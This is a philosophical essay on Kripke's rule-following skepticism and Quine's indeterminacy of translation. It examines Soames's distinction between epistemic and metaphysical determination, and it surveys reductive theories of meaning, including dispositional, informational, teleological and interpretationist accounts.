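Kripke's sceptic denies that anything about Ruth makes it true that she means addition by "plus". To each proposed fact, such as a disposition or a feeling she has when she adds, he replies that we could know all about it and still have no reason to conclude that she ought to answer "125". W. V. Quine argued similarly that all the physical facts together leave open how to translate a foreign word. Both seem to reason that because we can't deduce meaning from these facts, the facts don't determine it. That reasoning is legitimate only if we must be able to deduce meaning from whatever facts determine it.

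### Dispositions and Kripke's three objections

A natural reply to the sceptic is that Ruth was disposed to answer "125" all along. Nobody had ever asked her for 68 plus 57, but if anyone had, she would have given the sum. On the simplest dispositional theory, a speaker means addition by "plus" if and only if, for any two numbers m and n, she would answer the question "What is m plus n?" with their sum. Someone who meant quaddition would be disposed to answer "5" to 68 plus 57. Kripke raised three objections to this theory, based on finitude, error and normativity.

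Addition has a value for every pair of numbers, but some numbers are so long that Ruth would die before anyone finished reading them out to her, so she has no disposition to answer questions about them. Her dispositions therefore fit addition no better than they fit a function that agrees with addition for every pair she could handle and gives 5 for all the others. The same problem arises outside arithmetic. The word "fossil" applies to some objects that nobody will ever be able to examine, so nobody has any ordinary disposition to apply the word to them or withhold it.

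A defender may answer that Ruth *would* give the sum if she had enough time, memory and attention. This answer is circular if we grant her whatever she needs to carry out her intention to add, because we are then using what she means to explain what she means. If we instead grant her only a longer life and a much larger brain, we have little reason to be confident that she would use them to produce sums.

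People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Ruth regularly forgets to carry the one, and would answer "115" to 68 plus 57. According to the simple theory, the answers she would give fix which function she means, so "115" is correct and she doesn't mean addition. We want to say that she means addition and gets this sum wrong. The theorist could discount her dispositions to err, but the obvious way to identify them is to check which ones lead to answers other than the sum, and this again assumes that she means addition.

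Applying the theory only to a simpler notion, "the next number after", and defining addition from it leaves less room for error, but some numbers are still so long that Ruth couldn't give the next one. Appealing to her whole community's dispositions doesn't help either, because communities also make mistakes and run out of time.

The objection from normativity would remain even if Ruth were immortal and never made mistakes. Her disposition explains why she says "125", but the sceptic wanted to know why she *should* say it. Kripke complains that the theory does not rule out that her answer is "a mere jack-in-the-box unjustified and arbitrary response". Pinto (2001) develops this complaint in *Dispositionalism and Meaning Skepticism*. A disposition only causes answers, whereas meaning addition by "plus" makes some answers correct and others incorrect. A carburettor too can work correctly or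 incorrectly, depending on whether it mixes petrol and air in the right proportion. But a speaker, unlike a carburettor, normally knows what she is supposed to do and can guide her speech accordingly.

It is not clear how much of this a theory of meaning has to explain. Ruth ought to say "125" partly because of what she means, but also because 125 is the sum and because she ought to tell the truth. Liebesman's *The Normativity of Meaning* quotes Hattiangadi's analogy that a theory of rain doesn't have to account for the fact that she ought to carry an umbrella when it rains. A theory of meaning may likewise be able to leave the "ought" to be explained by ethics or by Ruth's own aims. But it still has to account for which answers would be correct, and a dispositional theorist who tries to do so faces the objections from finitude and error again.

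### Quine's translator

Quine's argument in *Word and Object* (1960) concerns a linguist translating a language that no outsider has studied. As Soames explains in *The Place of Quine* (2023), Quine allows the linguist only evidence about behaviour, chiefly about what he calls stimulus meaning. The stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a speaker at a time, consists of the situations in which the speaker would assent to it and those in which the speaker would dissent from it. A translation of a sentence about what is in plain view must preserve its stimulus meaning. The linguist can translate an expression as "not" only if adding it to a sentence reverses speakers' assent and dissent.

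Suppose the speakers assent to the one-word sentence "Gavagai?" in just about the situations in which we would assent to "Rabbit?". The linguist can then translate "Gavagai?" as "Rabbit?", but this doesn't settle what the *word* "gavagai" applies to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and brief temporal stages of a rabbit, and anyone who points to the rabbit also points to these. The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?". If the speakers say yes, "gavagai" seems not to mean "undetached rabbit part", because the ear and the foot are different parts of one rabbit.

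The linguist can't ask this question without a translation of "is the same as". Suppose "squiggle" is the local expression that seems to fit. The linguist can translate "gavagai" as "rabbit" and "squiggle" as "is the same as". The linguist can also translate "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" and "squiggle" as "is an undetached part of the same whole as", and the speakers' answers fit both pairs of translations. The two pairs contradict each other only if we add some further claims, including that rabbits are not undetached rabbit parts and that words which apply to different things differ in meaning. Quine's example is in one way harder than Kripke's. Ruth's answer to 68 plus 57 seems to support addition over quaddition, but in Quine's example the translator can adjust the translation of one word to compensate for another, whatever the speakers say.

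Noam Chomsky objected in 1969 that this is nothing special. The data in physics also fit more than one theory, and nobody infers that there are no facts about electrons. Quine replied that the case of translation is worse. Even if we take current physics to be true, and add every truth about nature that anyone could or could not observe, the choice between manuals remains open. Soames (2006), in *What we know now that we didn't know then*, quotes Quine's remark that the indeterminacy withstands "the whole truth about nature". From this reply Soames extracts an argument with two premises:

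- The physical truths determine all genuine truths.
- The physical truths do not determine translation. For any manual there is an incompatible one that accords with them equally well.

It follows that the statement that "gavagai" means the same as "rabbit" is not a genuine truth. Quine largely accepted such consequences and held that a strictly scientific description of the world has no place for the ordinary notion of meaning.

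The second premise is easy to believe. If we can't work out what people mean from the sounds they make in various surroundings, learning which of their neurons fire when they make them doesn't seem to help. Quine ignored the neurons for a different reason. He held that behaviour reveals everything there is to meaning, because we learn language by observing other people's behaviour. Byrne, in *Soames on Quine and Davidson*, points out that this doesn't follow. We learn about atoms from things we can observe, but facts about what we observe don't determine that there are atoms. According to Soames, the argument from physicalism attracted most of the attention after Michael Friedman criticized the behaviourist premise in 1975, partly because one can accept that argument without being a behaviourist.

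### Two senses of "determine"

In a 1997 paper Soames argued that Kripke's sceptic and Quine make the same mistake. As Pinto reports it, Soames reconstructs the sceptic's argument roughly as follows, where non-intentional facts are those we can describe without saying what anything means or is about:

1. If it is a fact that Ruth meant addition by "plus", then either non-intentional facts determine that she did, or it is a primitive fact.
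2. Non-intentional facts do not determine that she meant addition.
3. What she meant is not a primitive fact. If there is such a fact, non-intentional facts determine it.

Therefore it is not a fact that Ruth meant addition. The sceptic lets us cite her behaviour, sensations and mental images, if we assume nothing about what the images represent.

The argument is valid if "determine" has the same sense throughout, and Soames distinguishes two senses. In the epistemic sense, P determines Q only if someone who knew P could demonstrate Q without any more empirical information. In the metaphysical sense, P determines Q only if Q holds in every possible world in which P does. If a fact determined Ruth's meaning epistemically, anyone who knew it could in principle conclude from it alone that she ought to answer "125". For a fact to determine her meaning metaphysically, it would be enough that she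 ought to answer "125" in every world where that fact obtains.

If we read "determine" epistemically throughout, the second premise is plausible, since Ruth could know everything about her dispositions and still not be able to prove from them that "125" is correct. But it is unclear why we should accept the third. We are confident that we know what our words mean, but not that anyone could derive this knowledge, by reasoning alone, from a description that never mentions meaning.

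On the metaphysical reading, the third premise is the plausible one, because many philosophers believe that meaning supervenes on non-intentional facts. The sceptic then needs a reason to accept the second premise. A consequence can be necessary even if we can't deduce it, as the case of water and H2O suggests, so our inability to deduce what Ruth means from the facts about her isn't reason enough.

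Soames thinks that, in this sense, the second premise is false. Besides being disposed to answer questions, Ruth checks and revises her work, insists that each sum has only one answer, and tries to bring her answers into line with other people's. Soames is convinced that some suitably large collection of such facts necessitates that she means addition. The objections from finitude and error count against the theory that a speaker means whichever function her answers would match, but the facts about Ruth could still necessitate, in a more complicated way, that she means addition. Soames hasn't described how. His conviction rests on supervenience, and to answer the sceptic he needs only the fact that nobody has shown the second premise to be true.

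Soames diagnoses Quine's argument in the same way. If "determine" means necessitate, the physical truths plausibly determine all genuine truths, but nothing in Quine's example of rabbits and their parts shows that the physical truths fail to determine translation. If it means entail a priori, they may well fail to determine translation, but there is little reason to suppose that they determine every other truth. Soames also considers some readings on which the physical truths explain the others, or on which the others would hold if the physical truths did. He finds that the most obvious proposals fail, beg the question or are too vague to assess, though he allows in *The Place of Quine* that someone may yet find a relation that makes both premises plausible.

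### Friedman's strong and weak reduction

Quine would not have welcomed either of Soames's main readings, because he distrusted both necessity and a priori truth. On a reading closer to his outlook, the physical truths determine whatever follows logically from them together with true bridge laws. *Physicalism and the indeterminacy of translation* (Friedman 1975) uses a similar notion to state Quine's theses, and distinguishes two ways in which a theory of translation might reduce to physics.

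T₂ is *strongly* reducible to T₁ if we can derive all its theorems from T₁ with biconditional bridge laws, as in Nagel's model. Each basic predicate P of T₂ needs a true law of the form

for all x, x is P if and only if φ(x),

where φ is a formula of any complexity in the vocabulary of physics. *Weak* reduction is the same except that each predicate may correspond to a whole set of formulas φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. A thing has to be P if and only if it satisfies at least one of them. If the set is finite, we can join its members with "or" and get a strong reduction, so the two come apart only when the set is infinite. Friedman wanted to count weak reductions as genuine in order to make room for functionalists, who accept multiple realization.

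Soames finds this puzzling. Friedman's biconditionals only have to be true in the actual world, so a merely possible Martian whose meaning addition is realized in green slime doesn't affect them. No functionalist claims that infinitely many kinds of realization actually exist. So on Friedman's official definition, functionalists could expect a strong reduction and would not need a weak one. Soames suspects that Friedman implicitly wanted the formulas to match the predicate in all possible circumstances, or in all conceivable ones. But that requirement would reintroduce necessary or a priori consequence.

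If the bridge laws only have to be true, the standard is also too easy to meet. Suppose there are facts about which words mean the same. Only finitely many speakers have ever lived, and each has used finitely many words, so some enormous but finite physical formula matches "means the same as" for all the words anyone has used. This would be another list like the one for valence that Field criticized. Quine could reply that there are no facts for the list to match, but that is what he was trying to prove. Byrne reports Soames's conclusion that translation is determinate on this reading unless we beg the question in Quine's favour.

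Friedman took Quine's thesis to be that theories of translation are neither strongly nor weakly reducible to physics, and concluded that Quine had given no compelling argument for it. Soames calls this conclusion correct but understated.

### Objections to the diagnosis

Byrne doubts that the argument Soames criticizes was Quine's, because it has so little to do with language. Soames's own example is the sentence "I own a blue car". To deduce it from the truths of an ideal physics, we would have to define owning, being a car and being me in the vocabulary of that physics, and nobody has any idea how. So if the argument showed that translation is indeterminate, it would also show that car ownership is. Soames agrees that a good argument would depend on something special about meaning, but thinks Quine did not see that his own argument does not. This interpretation of Quine is debatable, but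 the example still supports Soames's point about deduction, because most of us would sooner give up the demand for a deduction than the belief that people own cars.

Byrne suggests that Quine might do better with an argument about use. Its premises are that translation is determinate only if the way people use words determines it, and that their use does not determine it. "Use" could include a word's role in silent thought as well as in speech. Soames replies that if silent thought includes believing and intending, the contents of those beliefs and intentions will presumably settle the translation. If it includes only something like inaudible whispers, he sees no way to support both premises without again using "determine" in two senses.

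Pinto objects that Soames has split one problem into two. In Pinto's view, a fact that constitutes Ruth's meaning must make some answers correct and also account for her knowledge of which answers those are. If her dispositions don't account for that knowledge, they don't constitute her meaning, whatever they necessitate. Kripke's text gives this some support, since he says any candidate should show how Ruth is justified in saying "125". But according to *Explaining away Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke repeatedly stresses that the paradox is metaphysical and not only epistemological, so the sceptic's opponents may cite facts that Ruth does not know.

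Pinto also holds, following Wittgenstein and Davidson, that speakers normally know what they mean without inferring it from anything. This weakens the case for requiring a deduction. If Ruth never inferred what she means from facts about her dispositions, then finding that those facts don't support the inference doesn't undermine her knowledge. We would still want an explanation of how she knows, but it could hardly include a proof that she never uses.

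Pinto also objects that supervenience can give us at best properties that actually apply to the same things, which falls short of necessitation. This is true of Davidson's weak supervenience, but not of the global thesis with metaphysical necessity. Soames needs the global thesis, and Pinto can fairly point out that Soames assumes it.

Speaks (2008), in *Some more proposed solutions to the skeptical paradox*, considers what follows if we accept Soames's diagnosis that the sceptic equivocates. On one reading of Soames, meaning supervenes on unproblematic facts, but there is no analysis of meaning in terms of them. Horgan's demand for an explanation of the supervenience would then still stand, and a dualist who believes in necessary connections could also accuse the sceptic of equivocating.

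### Deducing that there is water in the glass

Philosophers have argued about the same standard for reductions in general. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson, in "Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation" (2001), hold that reductively explaining a phenomenon requires that the underlying facts entail it a priori. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker had argued against such a requirement in "Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap" (1999). Both sides agree that it took empirical research to discover that water is H2O, but they disagree about whether someone who knew all the underlying facts could work out the rest by reasoning alone.

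Mehta, in *Phenomenal, normative, and other explanatory gaps*, describes how such a reasoner could proceed. It is arguably a conceptual truth that if a single kind of stuff plays the water role (it is clear and odourless, fills the rivers and lakes, causes certain experiences in me, and so on), then that stuff is what water is. The reasoner then needs to find out what plays the role, from four sorts of truths:

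- microphysical truths, which include or entail where H2O is and how it behaves
- truths about experience, which add how H2O looks, tastes and feels
- indexical truths about who and where the reasoner is, which exclude the possibility that the stuff in the local lakes is Putnam's XYZ
- the truth that the world contains nothing beyond what all this requires.

Together these entail that H2O alone plays the role. On Chalmers and Jackson's view, the reasoner doesn't need an explicit definition of water. Competent speakers can often say whether a word applies to a case once the case is fully described. For example, people recognized that a belief based on misleading evidence isn't knowledge even if it happens to be true, although no one had a satisfactory definition of knowledge.

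Block and Stalnaker deny that we have concepts rich enough to support these deductions. They argue that no amount of microphysics rules out a priori that some ghostly, non-physical stuff also fills the lakes and plays the water role. The last item on the list is meant to answer this worry. But Block and Stalnaker also explain why we accept that water is H2O, and their account adds a point about explanation to Smart's appeal to simplicity. If water and H2O were merely correlated, we could explain why H2O boils but not why water does. They compare this to a case in which some historians study Mark Twain and others study Samuel Clemens. When the two groups notice that their subjects were always in the same place, they do better to conclude that there was only one man than to look for a mechanism that kept two men together.

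Soames doesn't fully agree with either side, but he shares Block and Stalnaker's doubts about tying necessity to what we can know by reasoning alone. In *Substance and Significance* (2023) he objects to identifying metaphysical possibility with conceptual possibility, and notes that Chalmers describes necessity and apriority as different kinds of "truth in virtue of meaning". In the 1997 paper he also wondered whether genes meet the a priori standard. We can't derive from physics alone that genes are made of DNA unless "gene" and "DNA" have definitions that we can know a priori, and he wasn't certain whether they do.

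Even a successful deduction of this kind might not establish physicalism about meaning, because Chalmers and Jackson's base contains truths about experience as well as physical truths. A dualist about experience could therefore accept that an ideal reasoner could deduce from this base that Ruth means addition. The physicalist would also have to show either that the deduction does not use the truths about experience or that those truths are physical too.

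### What a missing deduction is evidence of

It is hard to see how believing that snow is white could be nothing more than being in a state described by its causes, its biology or the behaviour it produces. Mehta calls this the intentional explanatory gap, compares it with the gaps philosophers have found around experience and goodness, and grants that all these gaps are real. We can see how water could be nothing more than H2O because the concept of water supplies a condition that H2O turns out to meet. We know of no conceptual truth that supplies such a condition for belief or goodness without using other concepts from the same family. Anti-reductionists conclude that the best explanation of this difference is that the proposed reductions are false.

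Mehta explains the difference by how the concepts work. He thinks a gap arises whenever a concept is semantically basic, which means roughly that we do not understand it through concepts from other families. If the concept of meaning is semantically basic, we should expect every proposed reduction to leave a gap, even a correct one. Mehta argues that anti-reductionists have to accept this diagnosis too. They add that some basic concepts refer to metaphysically primitive things, but he denies that this addition explains anything.

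He observes that appealing to something non-physical doesn't close the gap. Suppose somebody proposes that Ruth's meaning addition consists in an arrangement of non-physical goo. Unless we already think of the goo as being *about* something, we will be just as puzzled about how an arrangement of it could amount to her meaning addition. The puzzlement arises for any base that we describe without semantic concepts, so it isn't a sign that meaning is non-physical.

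The diagnosis also explains why some reductions seem easier than others. A theorist who explains the meaning of Ruth's word by her intention is still using semantic concepts, so we may find the explanation illuminating even though it leaves the content of her thoughts unexplained. Speaks asks whether words and thoughts differ in this respect. If both supervene on the physical, why should we demand an analysis of what words mean but not of what thoughts are about? One answer is that we can explain words in terms of thoughts but have no analysis of thoughts themselves. That is a point about our concepts, however, and may show nothing about which facts are primitive.

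Mehta's argument removes one reason for rejecting all reductions of meaning, provided that the concept of meaning is basic, but it doesn't support any particular reduction. If the concept isn't basic, because we understand meaning through a role we can describe in other terms, a reductionist can still hope to deduce facts about meaning from physical facts.

### Which standard applies to Ruth

The standard a reductionist must meet depends on the kind of reduction she offers. If she follows Kim and defines meaning addition in terms of a causal role, she is making a claim about our concept of meaning. Someone who has that concept and knows all the relevant facts about Ruth should then be able to work out that Ruth means addition. If they can't, that is evidence against the definition.

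David Lewis's appeal to naturalness shows what such a deduction might look like. On his view, when several interpretations fit what a person says and does equally well, the most natural one is correct. Quaddition is less natural than addition because it is, as he puts it, "worse by a disjunction". To mean quaddition, Ruth would have to do something that counted against addition, such as announcing that she was going to tease the philosophers. She has done nothing of the kind, so by default she means addition.

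The deduction works only if we can know Lewis's principle by reflecting on what meaning is. If the principle is necessary but we have to discover it in some other way, Ruth's use and the naturalness of addition could still necessitate what she means, but we couldn't deduce it from them by reflection alone. The sceptic's opponents should therefore say whether they take the principle to be knowable by reflection or only necessary. Speaks also questions whether addition is more natural in any clear sense, and whether redness is more natural than a very slightly different colour.

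A reductionist who follows Smart and identifies meaning addition with some physical condition B makes no claim about our concept of meaning addition. She can adopt Block and Stalnaker's standard and argue that the identity is simpler and explains more than a mere correlation would. But simplicity in this sense doesn't yet favour addition, because identifying B with meaning *quaddition* would also leave one property where there seemed to be two.

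The two identities differ in what they explain. Suppose Ruth buys two things priced at 68 and 57, says "125", and hands over the right money. If she means addition, she got the sum right and paid accordingly. If she means quaddition, she made a mistake that happened to lead her to pay the right amount, and we would have to suppose the same about every large bill she has settled since. The first explanation is clearly better. But this comparison doesn't help us rule out that she means a function that agrees with addition for all the numbers she could ever handle and differs only beyond them, since no purchase will ever reveal the difference.

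The reductionist may appeal to simplicity again. Kripke anticipated this and thought it confused. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses, but the sceptic complains that he doesn't see what fact either hypothesis is supposed to describe. Block and Stalnaker's method works best when both parties already believe in the thing being explained, as everyone believes in water. A dualist about meaning believes that Ruth means addition, so a reductionist can fairly argue against the dualist that one property is better than two. The sceptic doesn't share that belief, so to answer him the reductionist needs a candidate for B that shows why addition, and not its rival, gives the correct answers even for numbers that Ruth will never reach.

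## Reductive theories of meaning put to the test

A reductionist who identifies Ruth's meaning addition by "plus" with some physical condition B has to say what B is. Philosophers have proposed several candidates, mostly for words simpler than "plus", so suppose that Ruth also means horse by "horse". Many of the proposals apply first to thoughts and only indirectly to speech, so for convenience we can pretend, as Boghossian (2015) does in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, that people think in English. Ruth then has the word "horse" in mind whenever she takes something to be a horse.

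On Boghossian's reading, Fodor thought that because he believed in supervenience, he had to state, in non-semantic, non-intentional terms, "sufficient conditions for one bit of the world to be about" another. If meaning supervenes on the physical, a complete physical description of Ruth's world is already such a condition. But that description is no more useful as a theory of meaning than Field's list was as a theory of valence.

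### Causes and information

Horses cause Ruth to think "horse", and a crude causal theory starts from there:

A word of Ruth's means F if and only if F is the property she is disposed to apply the word to.

Boghossian (1989) points out in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that on a dark night Ruth would also apply "horse" to a cow that looked enough like one. We would call this a mistake, but according to the crude theory her word means *horse or cow*, so she is right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It is Kripke's objection from error applied to causal theories, which Boghossian treats as one kind of dispositional theory. Asking whether other speakers agree with Ruth doesn't help because, as Boghossian remarks, if the cow can fool her, it can fool 17,000 people just like her.

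Fred Dretske tried to solve the problem in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). In his sense, a signal carries the information that something is F if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is F is 1, and without the signal it would be lower. Information of this kind is never false. If cows sometimes prompt Ruth to think "horse", her thought carries only the information that there is a horse or a cow in front of her. Dretske therefore restricted the theory to the period in which she learned the word:

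Ruth means F by a word if and only if, while she was learning it, her applying it to a thing came to carry the information that the thing was F.

A teacher corrects Ruth until she applies "horse" only to horses. On Dretske's proposal, the word then has its meaning, and she can later misapply it. The proposal is better read as an identity that we should accept if it explains enough. Dretske was not translating "means", which people can understand without any idea of conditional probability.

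Fodor objected that information depends on what would have happened as well as on what did. If a horsey-looking cow had turned up on a dark night during the lessons, Ruth would have called it a horse, so even then her word carried only the information that something was a horse or a cow. We could stipulate that the lessons exclude such situations, but if our reason is that Ruth would be *mistaken* in them, we are relying on what her word means. Dretske's best reply, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), was that learning gives an inner state the function of indicating something, and that things often fail to perform their functions. The theory then needs an account of functions.

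Fodor's own solution, most fully stated in *A Theory of Content* (1990), uses the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses but not the other way round. "Horse" means horse if:

- it is a law that horses cause people to think "horse"
- some things that are not horses also cause people to think "horse"
- these things would not do so if horses did not, but horses would still do so if these things did not.

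The cows Ruth sees on dark nights pass this test. They prompt her to think "horse" only because she takes them for horses, so if horses no longer had that effect, neither would cows. But if her night vision improved, horses would still prompt the thought and cows would not. Fodor called this pattern asymmetric dependence. He offered it only as a sufficient condition for meaning, and he expected it to hold because of laws of nature, not because of the meaning of the word "means".

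The hardest case concerns the way horses look. Horses affect Ruth's thoughts only through her senses, so if horsey appearances stopped prompting her to think "horse", horses would apparently stop prompting it too. By Fodor's test, her word should then mean *horsey appearance*. Fodor replied that no single appearance is essential. Ruth can recognize horses by their whinny, their hoofprints or a vet's report, and if one of these links were broken, the others would remain. The reply is plausible, but something must explain why these different routes all lead to "horse", and the obvious candidate is that Ruth treats them all as evidence of *horses*. Fodor could say that the dependence is enough, whatever explains it. We would then have a non-semantic condition for meaning horse, but we might still have to mention what Ruth means to explain why the condition holds.

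"Plus" raises a different problem for causal theories, since addition doesn't cause anyone's thoughts. Boghossian finds it very hard to see how causal relations to the environment could be relevant to what words for abstract objects mean.

### Ideal conditions and the holism of belief

Dretske's appeal to lessons is an instance of a general strategy, which is to find conditions in which Ruth cannot go wrong:

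One of Ruth's words means F if and only if, in conditions O, she is disposed to apply it to Fs and nothing else.

*The Rule-Following Considerations* requires that the optimal conditions in a dispositional theory of meaning exclude error, and that the theorist specify them without semantic or intentional terms. Boghossian argues that no conditions satisfy both requirements, because people form beliefs in the light of other beliefs.

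Suppose Ruth sees a currawong, a black-and-white Australian bird, and thinks "magpie". She may believe that magpies look like that, that the only birds nearby are magpies, or that the Pope, whom she trusts on everything, has declared this bird a magpie. With suitable background beliefs, almost anything can lead her to believe almost anything. Conditions O therefore have to exclude every set of beliefs that would lead her to think "magpie" in response to something else, and such sets seem endless. To exclude them in non-semantic terms, we would have to say in those terms what it is to have a belief with a given content. Anyone who could do that would already have a reductive theory of meaning and would not need conditions O.

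One could reply that we can exclude things without listing them. A physicist can specify a vacuum without naming every gas absent from it. Perhaps a neuroscientist could similarly specify a state in which no background beliefs affect how Ruth interprets what she sees. But she probably needs some background beliefs to recognize magpies at all. The theorist has to keep the helpful beliefs and exclude the misleading ones, and nobody knows how to do this in physical terms. This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't prove that no such conditions exist. Some physical condition might exclude all the misleading beliefs even if we don't describe it that way, so we have to examine particular proposals on their merits.

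A functionalist may also reply that we can define many beliefs together by their roles, as we might define "lock" and "key" together. Conditions O could then mention other beliefs without circularity. This is a good reply, but the roles would now mostly determine what Ruth's beliefs are about, and conditions O would be at most a small part of the theory.

Boghossian's other, quicker objection is that a theory that gives every concept infallible conditions treats shapes like pains. People may have special authority about their own pains, but we ordinarily think that whether a thing is square doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, however good the conditions.

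Dispositional theorists can avoid this objection by no longer requiring infallibility. In a symposium by Weir and Miller, Weir sketches a behaviourist programme for explaining the difference between how we apply terms and how we ought to, while Miller discusses the argument from holism. A more recent proposal, which Jared Warren made in 2020, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022):

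Ruth means addition by "plus" if and only if, in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, she is stably disposed to answer with the sum.

Situations are normal when nothing, such as drunkenness or exhaustion, is interfering with Ruth's thinking in general. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of wrong answers to right ones tends towards zero as she answers more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she might mean some other function and be answering incorrectly, and that the definition of "normal" could exclude this only by mentioning what she means. Warren can answer that nobody with this disposition does mean another function, because meaning addition consists in having it. This is consistent, but the sceptic can propose that meaning a deviant function consists in having the same disposition, so Warren needs a reason to prefer his own proposal.

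Boghossian adds that ideal conditions differ between creatures. People add best when they are rested and in a quiet room, but Jabba the Hutt might add best with loud noise and no sleep, and that wouldn't show that he cannot mean addition. The natural remedy is to say that conditions are ideal for a creature when its own mechanisms are working as they should.

### Biological functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On a common view this is because hearts pumped blood in our ancestors, which helps explain why we have hearts. A heart too weak to pump still has the function of pumping. Theorists who explain meaning by such functions, notably Millikan in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and Karen Neander in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), can therefore distinguish malfunction from a change of meaning. Simplified, their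 conditions are:

- Millikan: a state means that there is an F if and only if the mechanisms that use the state needed an F to be present in the past cases that explain why selection preserved them.
- Neander: a perceptual state means that there is an F if and only if the perceptual system has the function of producing that state in response to Fs.

Millikan also applies her theory to language. Speakers keep reproducing the word "horse" because it has often helped them and their hearers to deal with horses.

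Donald Davidson described a hard case for historical theories in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson's body nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, seems to recognize Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy there. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so according to these theories his states have no functions and aren't about anything. Davidson agreed that Swampman would mean nothing by "house", but many philosophers find this incredible.

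The Swampman case is compatible with the global supervenience of meaning on the physical, since Davidson and Swampman have different physical histories. It is a counterexample to historical theories only if Swampman has thoughts. Millikan replies that she is offering a theoretical definition, like that of water as H2O, rather than an analysis of our concept. Swampman's inner states could resemble thoughts without being thoughts, just as a liquid could look and taste like water without being water. Neander compares him with a swamp cow, which would lack the ancestry that biologists use to classify cows.

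These replies suit an identity theorist, who isn't trying to capture what we would say about every imaginary case. But such a theorist has to justify the identity by what it explains. A swamp duplicate of Ruth would have the same kinds of neurons producing the same movements, so it would also say "125" and hand over the right money. History explains how Ruth came to have her neurons, but it seems to add nothing to the explanation of what they do now. If we want the fact that Ruth means addition to help explain her present behaviour, this is a more serious problem than our intuitions about Swampman.

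Another much-discussed case is the frog, which snaps at small dark things that move past it. In the wild these are mostly flies, but it will also snap at a pellet. Does the state that triggers its tongue mean *fly*, *frog food* or *small dark moving thing*? Fodor objected that natural selection cannot determine the answer, because what the frog's ancestors ate fit all three descriptions. Millikan favours food, because that is what the frog's digestive system needed the state to correspond to. Neander favours the small dark moving thing, because that is what the visual system responds to. A frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore mistaken on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

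Fodor's objection is too hasty, because causal explanations distinguish properties that always occur together. A fly's size and movement activate the frog's visual system, while its nutrients keep the frog alive. But both explanations are true, and the theorist has to say which one fixes content. Neander argues that her choice fits the way neuroscientists describe vision. Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, is more cautious about what their practice shows. Experimenters look for features of a stimulus or of behaviour that correlate with neural activity, but in her view these features help determine content and are not the content itself, which she calls a heuristic gloss. Perhaps nothing settles exactly what a frog's state means, and the frog may not need a more definite meaning. This answer is harder to accept in Ruth's case, because she can distinguish flies from food and from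 moving dots.

Boghossian doubts that biology can distinguish addition from a function that differs from it only for numbers too large for humans to work with, since natural selection could hardly have favoured either. Millikan had discussed this kind of problem in a 1990 paper about hoverflies. A male hoverfly turns to intercept a female according to a rule that relates his turn to the movement of her image across his eye. Countless other rules, with exceptions for movements that never occurred, also fit every turn that successful hoverflies have made. But such exceptions play no part in explaining the hoverflies' success, so Millikan concludes that they are not part of the rule. This is the best reply available to a biological theorist. But it relies on a preference for explanations without exceptions that explain nothing, and other philosophers make a similar preference part of the theory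 of meaning itself.

### The best interpretation

David Lewis asked in "Radical Interpretation" (1974) how the facts about a man called Karl, described as a physical system, determine what he believes, desires and means. His answer, put in terms of Ruth, is roughly this:

Ruth means F by a word if and only if the best overall interpretation of her, given all the non-semantic facts, assigns F to the word.

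An interpretation in this sense is an assignment of contents to a person's states and words, which exists whether or not anybody interprets her. The best one fits what she does and makes her beliefs and desires as reasonable as possible. Lewis thought such requirements are implicit in our ordinary understanding of people, so his theory is close to functional reduction, in which we first work out what role contents have to play and then see which contents play it. In *The Inscrutability of Reference*, Williams (2005) develops interpretationism as a reductive account of all linguistic representation that doesn't revise our ordinary views about it.

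Lewis also discussed a version called global descriptivism. Stalnaker (2004) describes it in *Lewis on Intentionality* as roughly the view that the correct interpretation of a person's total theory is whichever admissible one comes closest to making the theory true. Stalnaker finds a tension between this view and Lewis's refusal to explain thought in terms of language.

Interpretationism faces a mathematical difficulty, because we can shuffle what words refer to without changing the truth conditions of any sentence. Take the ordinary interpretation of English and swap London with Sydney:

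1. "London" now refers to Sydney, and "Sydney" refers to London.
2. "Is rainy" now applies to Sydney if London is rainy, to London if Sydney is rainy, and to anything else if that thing is rainy.
3. We reinterpret all other names and predicates in the same way.

"London is rainy" is still true in exactly the circumstances in which London is rainy, because the two changes cancel out. Any evidence about which sentences Ruth accepts, and in what circumstances, therefore fits both interpretations. The threat, as Williams puts it, is that if nothing else is relevant, there is no fact of the matter whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. He describes a similar case for thought in *Reply to critics*, where a twisted interpretation assigns wildly wrong denotations to all of a woman's concepts but still gives her thoughts the right truth conditions.

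Lewis replied that some interpretations are more *eligible* than others because they assign more natural properties. Being rainy is not a perfectly natural property, but it is more natural than its shuffled counterpart. The same principle favours *green* over *grue*, the property of being green before a certain date and blue afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the proposal is not ad hoc, since Lewis already needed natural properties to explain what laws of nature are.

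Boghossian doubts that the appeal to naturalness extends to "plus". We can't define naturalness as whatever makes Ruth's word refer to addition. That would be like explaining the difference between knowledge and justified true belief by naming it "q". He also sees no single notion of naturalness that covers both functions on numbers and the properties that figure in laws. A defender might say that the more natural function is the one with the shorter definition. We can define addition by repeatedly taking the next number, while quaddition needs an extra clause. But if we start from a deviant notion of "next number", with an exception far along the series, ordinary addition may need the extra clause instead. So we can use the length of a definition to judge which function is more natural only if we already know which notions to start from.

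Williams raises another difficulty for eligibility. By a standard theorem of logic, any consistent first-order theory is true on some interpretation on which it is about numbers. If we measure a property's naturalness by how simply we can define it from the fundamental ones, the properties of being a city and being a horse rank low, since their definitions in terms of particles would be enormous. Williams considers "Pythagorean" worlds, in which the numerical interpretation would be the most eligible, so people who seemed to be discussing horses would be referring to numbers.

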